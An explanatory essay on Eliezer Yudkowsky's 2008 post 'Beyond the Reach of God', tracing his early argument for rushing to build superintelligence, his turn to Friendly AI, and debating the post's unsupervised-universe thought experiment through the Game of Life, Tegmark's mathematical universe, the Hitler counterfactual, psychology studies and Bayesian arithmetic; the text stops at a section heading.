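# Yudkowsky's "Beyond the Reach of God" (2008): the argument that nothing guarantees humanity a good future

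## What is the essay, and which mistake was it written to explain?

*Beyond the Reach of God* is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 October 2008. He argues that no God, historical trend or law of nature rules out terrible outcomes, including human extinction, and that many atheists still think as if something did. The essay centres on a thought experiment about a world that runs on fixed rules with nobody watching over it. Yudkowsky writes that he invented the experiment to smash his own optimism, after realising that this optimism had misled him. He says little in the essay about how it had misled him, because he had spent the previous few weeks explaining that to his readers.

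He was 29 at the time. Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as an AI researcher, a writer on decision theory and ethics, and the founder of LessWrong, the discussion site that now hosts his old posts. Overcoming Bias was a blog of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute about cognitive bias, the systematic mistakes that human minds tend to make. nameandnature (2008), a reader who recommended the blog to friends that October, named Yudkowsky as one of its main contributors. Yudkowsky had also founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original aim was to build a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. By 2008 he wanted something narrower, which he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose makers deliberately give it goals that are good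 for people.

In posts from September and October 2008, Yudkowsky describes how he got from the first aim to the second. *Raised in Technophilia* came out on 17 September, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* on 24 September, *My Naturalistic Awakening* a day later and *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* on 30 September. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* followed on 5 October, the day after "Beyond the Reach of God". Editors have disagreed about whether the essay belongs to the series. The old LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven posts and leaves it out. The later book edition, which has the same title, places it eleventh of twelve, with small changes of wording. The wiki's choice is understandable, since the essay is more general argument than autobiography. But Yudkowsky begins the second paragraph by looking back on "the magnitude of my own folly", and readers who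 skipped *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* will not know what the folly was.

### The argument of Eliezer1997

The mistake began with Yudkowsky's upbringing. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to writers who were predicting famine and exhausted resources. He writes in *Raised in Technophilia* that he grew up believing scientists and engineers had raised everyone's standard of living, and that their opponents were the sort of people who had once fought against smallpox vaccination and steam engines. When somebody remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he took it as a bid for easy applause or a covert attempt to regulate the technology out of existence.

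On top of this he built a proof, or what he took for one. In 2008 he calls the person who believed it Eliezer1997, and in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructs the reasoning roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows whether life has a meaning.
2. If it has none, every outcome has a utility of zero. That possibility favours no option over any other, so it drops out of the calculation.
3. One can therefore act as if life is known to have a meaning, without knowing what the meaning is.
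4. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so the problem is probably too hard for them. A superintelligence could solve it.
5. A superintelligence that worked out the right thing to do would do it.
6. So the right thing for humans to do is to build a superintelligence, and quickly.

He had a reply ready for anyone who feared that the machine would wipe out humanity. He would say that the objector must think either that wiping out humanity is right or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong.

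Step 2 is ordinary expected-utility arithmetic. Write *p* for the probability that life has a meaning, and *U* for how good an option is if it does. Then option A beats option B by

EU(A) − EU(B) = *p* [*U*(A) − *U*(B)] + (1 − *p*) [0 − 0]

and the last term vanishes. As long as *p* is above zero, only the meaningful case affects which option comes out ahead.

The arithmetic is correct, but by Yudkowsky's own later account, he misunderstood the zero. He was thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, so that a meaningless life contained none. A utility function only records preferences. Adding the same constant to every value leaves those preferences unchanged, so zero has no special significance, and he points out that the argument would have worked equally well with 100 in every place. The term cancels because all the options score the same. The premise that no cosmic meaning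 exists doesn't imply that they do, because people may still prefer some outcomes to others (living to dying, say) whether or not those preferences have a cosmic basis. If the second bracket includes their preferences, it is no longer zero.

The second fault is in step 5. Eliezer1997 thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, something that would bind any mind that derived it. He assumed without noticing that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, his reply to objectors also fails, because one can consistently say that the machine would kill everybody, that this would be wrong, and that the wrongness would not stop it.

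Yudkowsky criticises the proof's effect on his standards almost as harshly. Having shown that the meaningless case could be ignored, he saw no need to define "meaning" or "intelligence" rigorously. He knew the old objection that an "ought" can follow only from another "ought", but he treated it, like consciousness and the existence of the universe, as a mystery beyond human reach and left it for the superintelligence to solve. He writes that he was good at refuting people and could have found the flaw in his own position if he had wanted to.

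### How it came apart

Yudkowsky's thinking first began to change in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Fellow enthusiasts were saying that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon and that offence had been beating defence since 1945. By the end of the debate, he had realised for the first time that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. He still planned to pursue AI as fast as possible, but now his reason was to build it before nanotechnology was developed.

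*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes a smaller question that bothered Yudkowsky in 2000, which was whether some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. One such person was presumably Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's first funder, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under a misunderstanding. His premises allowed him to dismiss the question, since if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences is not right either. But people with such preferences would have a reason to oppose his project now, and he thought he had proved that no justified conflict over it could exist. So he set out to patch the proof with a fallback morality, to be programmed into the AI just in case. To do this, he had to think for the first time about how a programmer would specify a morality. He now thinks that work saved him and that his reasons for starting it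 are irrelevant.

Through 2001, Friendly AI remained a contingency plan for Yudkowsky. He could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without ever having to say "oops". In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes how little his strategy changed after he gave up the assumption that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. He dropped a 1999 scheme for a huge open-source AI project, but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

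Yudkowsky finally gave up the old view because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot turned on a device that forces a chosen outcome to happen without any thinking. He already knew of two very different things that produce designs, human intelligence and natural selection, and this third example showed him what they had in common: each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible. He called this an optimisation process. Such a process can have any target, including a meaningless one. When he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that, so far as the design made sense, it would have killed everyone and turned the reachable universe into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* recounts that he then called a "full stop", threw out his old theories and took up probability theory and decision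 theory.

Yudkowsky dates the realisation to late 2002 in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, while the LessWrong Wiki gives 2003. He warns that he is unsure of the order of these events, let alone the year, and a commenter under *My Naturalistic Awakening* remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. On any of these dates, his change of mind was at least five years old when the essay appeared in October 2008. He was explaining to others how he had come to have faith in the future without knowing it.

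*Beyond the Reach of God* adds that explanation to the earlier posts. Yudkowsky writes that the root of his folly was a disbelief in the future's vulnerability. He would never have asserted it as a proposition; it was "more like something inside" him that kept expecting everything to be all right in the end. In this report, a "guarantee" means the belief, spoken or unspoken, that something rules out sufficiently bad outcomes in advance. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he compares his own belief to the way teenagers think about seat belts. They would say they aren't indestructible if asked, but their own death is not quite real to them. He adds that he always wore his own seat belt, but thought nothing could destroy the future.

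### What he wrote in the 1990s

Yudkowsky was 29 when he wrote this account of himself at 17 to 23, and he says he cannot bear to reread his old writing. But the archives of the mailing list he argued on have survived, and they support his summary of the argument quite well.

On 3 December 1996, in a message titled *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky defended the claim that the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would be ethical. He argued that people justify most goals by some further goal, as when someone crosses the room to get a tissue and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The Meaning of Life would be a goal that justifies itself, and like a First Cause it should be the same for every observer. Any mind that questioned all its goals would therefore look for it. He concluded that the Powers "will be ethical and they won't knock us off". If our lives turned out to have no objective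 meaning, he did not care ethically whether the Powers ground us up for atoms. This is a blunter version of step 2 than the one he gives in 2008. He also attached a condition to step 5, that the Meaning must be able to override any goals the builders had put in. He took this as a reason for builders not to put any in.

In September 1998, Yudkowsky wrote *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (the Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human minds arrive and human forecasting fails). He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would keep them from taking people apart for spare atoms, since efficiency might require it. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, those he loved and the entire human race.

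Three months later the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who went on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute, raised the decisive objection. In the exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quotes and answers, Bostrom doubted that being superintelligent implies being moral, since some very intelligent people are also very wicked. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind might recognise what is good and still not act on it, so its builders should give it strong moral drives and a high regard for human survival. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He warned that if the builders defined "human" too rigidly, the machine might keep people alive for googolplexes of years, forbidden to change and screaming with boredom. He thought it was better to have the machine seek correct answers than to give it a set of them, and that it would be immoral to make sure it was kind to humans.

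Yudkowsky's worry about rigid definitions was reasonable, and it is a large part of why Friendly AI is hard. But he was using it as a reason not to attempt Friendly AI at all, and Bostrom was right on the main point four years before Yudkowsky agreed.

### Had he really thought extinction impossible?

These messages are hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's statement in the essay that he once believed the extinction of humanity "was not allowed". In 1998 he told a mailing list that he had made his peace with extinction, and he also discussed extinction by nanotechnology. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, notes that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive suddenly and "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result, and that this was a substantial part of the case for founding the institute.

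Taken literally, the sentence fits Yudkowsky's views in 1996 but fits those of September 1998 badly. A narrower version is more accurate. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he says that even after admitting that nanotechnology could kill everyone, he believed the Singularity was invulnerable. If humanity lasted long enough to reach it, the Singularity would be too smart to be corrupted or lost. He expressed the same view in the 1998 message, where he wrote that humanity might die, but "giving birth to something greater", and so giving meaning to all its dead ancestors. People who study these risks use the term "existential catastrophe" for both human extinction and the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. Yudkowsky could face extinction because he did not expect it to bring that loss. He did allow that life might be meaningless, but on his premises nothing would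 be lost in that case. His dark alternatives did not include the outcome he later saw in his own design, in which everybody dies and only a heap of idle computers is left.

The distinction between stated and unspoken belief seems to partly explain the rest. In the December exchange, Yudkowsky said that if superintelligences were not bound by morality "we have a REAL problem", and added that he saw no way to find out except by trying it. Someone who really believed in that possibility would presumably have slowed down. In September he had written that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed as the probabilities of the bad outcomes moved between 0% and 90%, and he offered this as a sign of clear thinking.

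But the same indifference can be explained without a hidden belief. If you accept the six steps, the plan is right whatever the odds of dying, so someone who sincerely believed a bad argument would have behaved exactly as Yudkowsky did. The better evidence comes from 2001, when he had begun to doubt the argument but kept the plan. By then he had some other reason for keeping it. That reason could have been an unspoken belief that a good outcome was guaranteed, but it could also have been pride. Yudkowsky mentions that saying "I'm not ready to write code" meant losing a great deal of status among people who wanted to build AI, and that he flinched from saying it. He thinks the guarantee mattered more than the pride, but the only evidence is his own account, given years later, of a belief he says he never put into words.

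## How does the thought experiment work?

An unstated belief is hard to argue against. In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky describes one world where something guarantees humanity a good future and another where nothing does, so that readers can notice which one their own reasoning fits. He calls the first the God-universe. The second, the what-if universe, has only starting conditions and rules. Each step follows from the one before, and nothing checks whether the result is fair. The LessWrong wiki entry *Unsupervised Universe* calls the two worlds "supervised" and "unsupervised".

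The argument has five steps:

1. In the God-universe, God does not grant every wish, but there is some threshold of horror at which he steps in.
2. Nobody can escape him by simulating a cruel world on a computer, because he can alter the computer.
3. He cannot alter the answer to a mathematical question, such as what follows from certain starting conditions under certain rules.
4. In the universe that such a question describes, disease teaches no lessons and a murderous tyrant may live happily and go unpunished, because no rule refers to guilt or innocence.
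5. That universe looks like ours.

In step 1, Yudkowsky recalls his childhood in an Orthodox Jewish family, when he believed in God as children do, with real expectations about what God would and wouldn't do. He didn't expect God to fetch him a lemonade from the refrigerator, and this didn't shake his faith, since good parents don't do everything their children ask either. But few loving parents would let a toddler be run over by a car to teach it self-reliance. A child can imagine arguing about what God would allow, but takes it for granted that there is a limit. For Yudkowsky, the obvious example of something God wouldn't allow was true death, the complete annihilation of a mind. He regards the idea of a God who never intervenes, however bad things get, as an attempt to protect belief in God from evidence.

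The protection depends on God's goodness as well as his power. A commenter called Ian C. asked why anyone would feel safer with a God, who could get bored and delete humanity in an instant, when an earthly tyrant has to build tanks first. Nobody would feel safer with an indifferent God, but Yudkowsky stipulates a benevolent one.

In step 3, somebody programs a world whose inhabitants will suffer endless torture for no reason. In the God-universe, God changes the state of the computer's transistors so that the torture never happens. Yudkowsky then asks what the program would do if nobody interfered. A believer can consider this question without giving up any beliefs, because the answer is the same whether or not God exists. To deny that, a believer would have to think that God can make contradictions true, which Yudkowsky doesn't remember believing even as a very young child.

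### Three cells in a row

His example of a simulated world is the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It runs on an unbounded grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all the cells update at once. Myreen and Carneiro (2025), in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, give the exact rules:

- A live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it dies.
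- A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. Otherwise it stays dead.

Yudkowsky words the rules of Conway's Game of Life loosely. He writes that cells with three living neighbours "stay alive", cells with two stay the same, and all others die. Taken literally, this means no dead cell ever comes alive, so patterns could never grow. He evidently meant that a cell with three living neighbours is alive at the next step whether or not it was alive before. With that correction, his version is equivalent to the standard rules.

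The smallest pattern that does anything interesting is the "blinker", three live cells in a row. Below, a hash marks a live cell and a dot marks a dead one. The second grid shows how many live neighbours each cell has at the start.

```
Start        Neighbours    Step 1       Step 2
. . . . .    1 2 3 2 1     . . # . .    . . . . .
. # # # .    1 1 2 1 1     . . # . .    . # # # .
. . . . .    1 2 3 2 1     . . # . .    . . . . .
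```

The two end cells have one live neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below it have three each, so they come alive, and the row becomes a column. At the second step, by the same rules, the top and bottom cells die, the cells to the left and right of the middle come alive, and the column becomes a row again. The pattern repeats forever unless something else on the grid runs into it.

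If God disliked blinkers and wiped this one off the screen after the first step, the screen would stay blank. But the rules would still give a row of three cells at step two, and anyone could confirm this by hand.

When Yudkowsky writes that "anything at all can happen" in an unprotected world, he means that the rules never exclude an outcome for being bad. They can still exclude outcomes for other reasons. In the Game of Life, for example, only one sequence of events can follow from any given start.

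In step 4, Yudkowsky applies this to a much larger pattern. If life evolves there, it might include conscious animals without hands to improve their condition, and conscious wolves that eat them without ever thinking it wrong. People would fall ill because viruses had evolved too. The equivalent of Genghis Khan could murder a million people, laugh about it, and have a happier life than the average person. In the God-universe, God would at least cast some gloom over the Khan's heart, but in the what-if universe the victims survive only if the right cells happen to be live or dead.

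### From three cells to a mind

A blinker can't suffer, and the argument needs victims. This is why Yudkowsky mentions that the Game of Life is Turing-complete, which means that given enough space and time it can carry out any computation that a computer can. (The proof cited in *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) is Rendell's, from 2011, but Conway and others had described how to do it decades earlier.)

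The construction uses small patterns that travel. A "glider", left alone, reappears in the same shape one cell away diagonally every four steps, and a larger pattern called a glider gun emits a new glider every 30 steps. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, where a glider means 1 and a gap means 0. If streams *a* and *b* cross so that gliders that meet destroy each other, a glider from *a* gets through only when *b* has a gap, so the output is "*a* and not *b*". Replacing *a* with an unbroken stream of 1s gives "not *b*". Combining these two gates gives "*a* and *b*", and "not" and "and" are enough to build any logic circuit. Myreen and Carneiro assembled such gates into a block of 3,150 by 3,150 cells that behaves like a single cell of a bigger Game of Life, and verified with a theorem-proving program that it works.

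If a mind is a computation, some starting pattern in the Game of Life contains one. Yudkowsky concludes that somebody could build a sentient being there, though perhaps a fragile and awkward one. A commenter, Chad, objected that this was a leap. Another, gwern, told him that anyone who doubted even the possibility was in the wrong place. Chad replied that he believed a machine could capture human thought, but that nobody had proved it.

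Chad was right about the logic. Getting from Turing-completeness to a conscious being requires two further premises, that a computer could in principle calculate everything a conscious brain does, and that the calculation would itself be conscious. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the first and the philosopher John Searle rejects the second. One reader, DSimon, defended the second with the "anti-zombie principle", roughly the idea that an exact physical copy of a conscious person could not lack an inner life. But a pattern of cells would copy only the calculation, so the principle does not settle the matter unless we also assume that the calculation is what matters for consciousness.

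PaulBecon challenged the first premise by citing a 2015 result that no general method can determine a certain energy gap in materials. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because there is also no general method to tell whether one pattern in the Game of Life will ever lead to another, even though each step is easy to compute.

Religious readers may reject both premises. Kyro argued that if God exists, consciousness requires an immaterial soul, so simulated people cannot suffer and God has no reason to interfere with the computer. hwc replied by imagining a creator whose creatures are conscious simply because of how their matter is organised, and Said Achmiz pointed out that an omnipotent God could give simulated people souls.

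The argument doesn't need any of these replies, because it doesn't depend on the Game of Life. One can ask the same what-if question about atoms and the laws of physics, and let consciousness arise however it does in our world. If consciousness requires a soul, the starting conditions can include souls and the rules can cover how they attach to bodies. Unless some rule also protects the innocent, the Khan's victims are no better off. The Game of Life is useful mainly because its rules are short enough for a reader to check that none of them protects the innocent.

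### Could fairness emerge without a rule?

But reading through the rules may not be enough to tell whether the world is fair. A commenter quoted John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who had hoped in the 1950s that finding the smallest universal computer would reveal something about the nature of computation. Instead, as people found simpler machines, the encodings needed to make them do anything grew more elaborate. The commenter argued that, similarly, a sentient being in the Game of Life would need perhaps terabytes of starting pattern, which would encode its own complicated rules for handling information and drawing inferences. To find out whether the world is fair, one would have to study those higher-level rules, which could run on any other universal machine. The commenter thought it implausible that sentient beings require some built-in fairness, or that tyrants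 can't exist without that shade of gloom, but said that Conway's rules were irrelevant to both questions.

I think this is the best objection in the thread, and the glider shows why.

No rule mentions gliders, yet every undisturbed glider travels diagonally at the same speed. A world can therefore have regularities that nobody wrote into it, so the lack of a rule about innocence does not prove that the world lacks fairness. Another reader, deeb, added that nobody can know which moral features will emerge until the simulation has run. Conway wanted this kind of unpredictability. According to *Conways game of life as an analogue to a habitable world* (2024), he was looking for a universal game whose outcomes were not trivial to work out from the start.

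A reply to the McCarthy comment pointed out that such a constraint, if it existed, would belong to the patterns and not to the material they run on. In our world, it would be "a property of people and societies" rather than a decree built into the universe, so people could investigate it like any other fact about themselves. The reply concedes that some fairness may exist, but it changes what kind of evidence could support a belief in it.

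Another, simpler reply is that we already live in a world with sentient beings and can observe what happens to them. Infants die of infections, so any regularities that favour the innocent are too weak to prevent that. Weaker regularities remain possible, for example that cruel regimes tend to collapse, but such a tendency would not guarantee a good outcome, and we could only learn how strong it is by studying history.

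### What a believer can answer

Commenters on the essay raised several long-standing theist replies to the existence of evil. A.R. took Yudkowsky to be arguing that God doesn't exist because bad things happen, and gave the standard rebuttal that humans cause evil by abusing their free will. One reader answered that this explains murder but not disease. Lee6 suggested that God cares less about people's circumstances than about how they respond to them, and that life on earth may serve to sort the good from the bad. Abe asked why a being who can create minds at will should hesitate to destroy them, and thought the horror of annihilation was a modern Western sentiment that Yudkowsky had attributed to God. Others noted that some schools of Buddhism accept the end of the self, contrary to what the essay suggests, and that the Talmud tells of souls being destroyed.

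The reply that causes the most trouble for step 5 came from an atheist. He asked how, if he ran a cruel Game of Life and God never changed a cell, he would know that God hadn't taken the victims' souls to heaven. Another commenter suggested that God might switch off the victims' inner experience and leave every cell as it was. In either case, the world would look unsupervised both from the inside and to the programmer, but nothing unbearable would have happened to anybody. The first case would even fit Yudkowsky's own description of the God-universe, where no soul need fear true annihilation.

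So the resemblance in step 5 is some evidence against a God who prevents horrors on earth, but not against one who makes up for them afterwards. To conclude that we live in the what-if universe, one needs independent reasons for atheism. The essay doesn't give any; it presupposes atheism. One reader told A.R. that its message is to act as though God won't save you.

This is less of a weakness than it would be in a work of theology. Yudkowsky is writing for people who already reject God and "still think as if certain things are not allowed". They might assume, for instance, that something as small as one man's choice of career could not have prevented a world war. The thought experiment uses God to help them recognise this habit of thought. They need only agree that the habit would make sense if God existed, and then notice that they don't believe he does.

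### If every mathematical structure exists

The physicist Max Tegmark has a proposal that would make the what-if universe real. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) argues that if there is a reality independent of humans, a complete description of it must be free of human concepts, and that whatever has such a description is a mathematical structure. On this view, our universe is one structure among many. *Some Comments on "The Mathematical Universe"* (2009), a critique, spells out the further claim that a physically existing universe corresponds to every possible structure. Structures don't begin or end, and Tegmark compares one to an entire videotape, and the passage of time to how the tape seems to an observer who is part of it.

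The blogger Scott Alexander applies this to the Game of Life in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*. He writes that if a computer can be conscious, some version of the game contains a conscious being, and that on Tegmark's view this being has its experiences even if nobody ever builds a computer to run the game.

This would make the thought experiment considerably darker. In step 2, God saves the victims by changing the transistors. If Tegmark is right, that changes only what the computer does, and the structure in which the torture continues exists anyway. A God who can't alter mathematics could then protect his own part of reality but could not prevent sufficiently awful things from happening elsewhere, so the God-universe as Yudkowsky defines it would be impossible. One commenter noticed this, but added that some structures would contain a God-like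 being who does supervise events. People with exactly our experiences might exist in both supervised and unsupervised structures, and we would then have to ask what share of them are supervised.

Yudkowsky doesn't rely on any of this. He asks readers to imagine that they live in a world of pure mathematics. When the commenter Recovering Irrationalist asked whether we actually do, Yudkowsky said he had considered the idea and saw two problems. First, finding mathematics impossible to disbelieve does not explain why it exists. Second, the idea does not explain why we find ourselves in an orderly universe, with orderly memories, when so many possible structures are disorderly. The usual answer to the second problem is to give simpler structures more weight, as Alexander does, though he admits that simplicity is hard to define objectively.

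Tegmark's main argument also has a gap. *Our Mathematical Universe?* (2014), a review of his later book, accepts that reality must have a description free of anything subjective, but argues that this shows only that reality instantiates a mathematical structure, not that it is one. Three apples, for example, instantiate the number three without being a number. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim. If our universe follows its rules and nobody supervises it, the Khan's victims are in the same position whether or not the universe is made of mathematics.

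## Does the argument show that fear for the future is justified?

Yudkowsky complains that many of his fellow atheists still believe in a guarantee but rely on something other than God to enforce it. He names democracy, technology and "positive-sum games", meaning dealings such as trade from which every party can gain. He says these things are sacred to the people who trust them. Such people will admit that bad things sometimes happen, but not that the thing they trust could lead to anything really bad, or suffer permanent damage without some compensating benefit.

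Yudkowsky argues that people who don't believe in God can still trust something else to rule out the worst outcomes. They may believe that history can't turn permanently from mutual gain to mutual loss, that modern liberal democracies will never legalise torture, or that no single invention can do more harm than all earlier technology has done good. He includes Karl Marx, who he thinks believed in a divine plan without believing in God. He also includes any of his fellow rationalists who think that a rationalist with a full understanding of the danger must surely find a way out, because they trust rationality in the same way.

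People who hold these beliefs have arguments for them, some of them clever, but Yudkowsky suspects that they felt that such things are not allowed before they had the arguments. He therefore proposes that before arguing about how likely an outcome is, a person should name what would prevent it and picture at least one universe, running on fixed laws, in which it happens and nobody can have it reversed. Someone who can't do this isn't yet "ready to argue probabilities".

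Someone who is sure that democracies will never legalise torture might say that voters and courts prevent it. But frightened voters could elect a government that appoints compliant judges, and no law of physics forbids that. Voters and courts are still good reasons to think legalisation very unlikely, but having pictured how they could fail, the person can now ask how strong those reasons are.

The test is easy to pass, though, because almost anything short of a contradiction, even perpetual motion, happens in some lawful universe. A person who passes has shown that they are willing to consider the outcome, but has learned nothing yet about how much to fear it.

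### Would the war have come without Hitler?

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the conception of Adolf Hitler. If Hitler's parents had made love an hour earlier, a different sperm would have fertilised the egg. Yudkowsky rejects as unreasonable the common view that somebody else would then have taken Hitler's role and the Second World War would have happened in much the same way. From his reading, he believed that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often in defiance of his generals, and he had heard of no empirical reason to doubt this. He thought people doubted it mainly because they refused to accept that millions of deaths could depend on something so small.

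A commenter gave an empirical reason to think that war could have come without Hitler. In 1919 the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing the next war, because it left people in such unbearable conditions that they would listen to any "instruction of hope, illusion or revenge". Keynes had no doubt never heard of Hitler, who was then an army informer spying on a tiny party, though Mussolini was much better known. The commenter described Europe as a tinderbox that any of many matches might have lit. Another reader, kilobug, cited the Dreyfus affair, Franco and the crash of 1929 as further signs that the whole continent was ready for fascism, and thought it very unlikely that a single change could have prevented the war.

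Yudkowsky replied that the history of the century would have gone "substantially differently", and that the Second World War might not have happened. He said he had never claimed that Germany would have been fine or would not have started a war. He thought Hitler's idiosyncrasies had directed too many events to leave much room for determinism.

A reader called pnrjulius objected to that last word, since Yudkowsky believes that physics is fully deterministic. If it is, Hitler's birth and the war both followed from the state of the universe long before. Yudkowsky explained that he meant "macroscopic determinism", the belief that an outcome was not sensitive to small thermal fluctuations, the random jostling of molecules. If he is hungry and somebody offers him a tasty hamburger, he will accept it almost regardless of those fluctuations. Likewise, if Zimbabwe prints more money, its inflation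 will rise. But which sperm reaches an egg first is sensitive to them. Another reader suggested "stability" as the nearest mathematical term, since small changes to the input of a stable process cause only small changes later.

On this definition, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. An outcome can be stable under one description and unstable under another. "Another major European war" may have been close to certain from 1919, while the Holocaust, the invasion of the Soviet Union and the way the war ended depended on one man. An outcome can also be stable from one date but not from an earlier one. Even if war was close to certain after Versailles, it may not have been when Hitler was conceived three decades earlier. The commenter who quoted Keynes said he objected only to applying Yudkowsky's general thesis to this war, not to the thesis itself.

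Yudkowsky was wrong about why people doubt him, at least in this reader's case. Keynes's warning is about economics and resentment, and one can accept it without feeling that big effects need big causes. But the warning doesn't show that a good future is guaranteed. If war was coming whoever led Germany, the stable outcome was a catastrophe. Removing Hitler might also have made things worse. One reader expected that General Ludendorff would have taken over and been more dangerous, and another had seen an argument that Hitler's interference lost Germany a war it could have won. Anyone who wanted to feel safe about the future on these grounds would need evidence that good outcomes are the stable ones, and neither side offered any.

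### Do non-believers expect events to have a purpose?

Yudkowsky gives no evidence of how common belief in a secular guarantee is, beyond his own case and his examples. A few readers commented that they recognised the belief in themselves. One had thought he already knew all this, but found that deep down he had still been assuming the future wasn't really at risk. Another described having to consciously suppress an impulse to disbelieve that extinction could happen. But people who comment to agree with an essay are a poor sample for judging how common the belief is.

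Psychologists have studied the related question of whether non-believers see a purpose behind events in their own lives. Throughout 2009, Bethany Heywood interviewed 34 atheists and 34 believers from Britain and the United States by instant messenger about major turning points in their lives. Her supervisor, Jesse Bering, calls the difference between the two groups "statistically negligible" in a passage quoted in *Underneath it all, do atheists believe things happen for a reason?* In the published version, however, the atheists gave significantly fewer explanations in terms of purpose than the believers did, though according to ProSocial World's *Meant to be*, they still gave more than their stated beliefs would suggest. One participant, who had been made redundant that day, had noticed the thought that perhaps it was meant to happen so that a better job could turn up.

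*Do even atheists see a purpose behind random life events?* (Patheos, 2013) describes two explanations that Heywood and Bering considered. Perhaps everybody has the habit of seeing purpose in such events, and atheists are better at overriding it, with occasional slips. Or perhaps atheists have less of the habit to begin with, possibly because they are weaker at understanding other minds. The blogger found the second explanation far-fetched and thought atheists are simply more relaxed about coincidence.

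A related comparison favours the first explanation. Scientific American's *People with Asperger's less likely to see purpose behind the events* reports that atheists often gave answers like "there is no reason why; things just happen", and that people with Asperger's syndrome were significantly less likely to do so. The article interprets this as a sign that the atheists had thought of a purpose and then rejected it, while the people with Asperger's never thought of one. That would fit Yudkowsky's idea that a belief can persist in someone who denies it. But an atheist who is used to arguing with believers might give the same answer without being at all inclined to see a purpose.

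*Why did this happen to me?* (Banerjee and Bloom, 2014) reports three studies of individual differences, in which people who were better at working out what others think and feel were more likely to believe in fate and to see purposeful causes in their own lives. Banerjee and Bloom concluded that such beliefs do not depend on a belief in God. According to Yale Scientific's summary of their work, *The search for meaning may begin in children* (2014), believers were more inclined to hold them, but non-believers shared the inclination "to an extent".

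These results make it plausible that people can stop believing in God but keep a habit of thought that fits better with belief. They don't establish Yudkowsky's claim, because the participants were explaining personal events that had already happened. Someone who thinks losing their job was meant to be may still be terrified of nuclear war. Even proof that people feel safe for bad reasons wouldn't show that they are in danger.

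### From possible to likely

Robin Hanson, an economist who also wrote for Overcoming Bias, agreed in a comment on the essay that very bad things can happen for little reason. But he said readers would still want positive arguments before assigning large probabilities to the scenarios Yudkowsky wanted them to worry about. Yudkowsky answered "fair enough", but added that no amount of argument will convince someone in the mood of *zettai daijobu da yo*, Japanese for roughly "everything will definitely be all right".

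Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why both of them were right. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | catastrophe) / P(evidence | no catastrophe)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a piece of evidence is 20 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if none is.

| Probability before | Evidence | Odds after | Probability after |
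| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 times likelier under catastrophe | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 20 times likelier under catastrophe | 20 to 99 | about 17% |
| 1% | none | 1 to 99 | 1% |

Yudkowsky's remark is about the first row. A person who starts at zero stays there, since zero times anything is zero, but somebody who starts at one in a million reaches about 76% after five independent pieces of evidence of this strength. Hanson's remark is about the last row. A reader who no longer believes in the guarantee has a reason to abandon a probability of zero, but the thought experiment contains no evidence that would take anybody from 1% to 17%.

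Giving up the guarantee may still change an estimate that rested on it. Someone who put the risk at 1% mainly because disasters on that scale felt impossible needs to estimate it again. Technology's good record so far is still evidence and may justify a low estimate, but it can't justify an estimate of zero.

One commenter, Zubon, tried to get from "possible" to "certain" by waiting long enough. If there is any chance of annihilation, however small, then over infinite time it will happen. Others replied that this assumes too much about how the risk behaves over time. If *r*₁ is the risk in the first century given survival until then, *r*₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is

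(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) … (1 − *r*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

With a constant risk of 10% per century, the chance of surviving is 35% after ten centuries and half a percent after fifty. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance never falls below 81%. One reader suggested that the chance stays above zero if the risk in the *n*th period is below 1/*n*, but that isn't quite enough, because the risks have to add up to a finite total. So extinction is not certain in a neutral universe. How much there is to fear depends on how large the risks are and how quickly they fall, and the essay has no figures for either.

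### Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster

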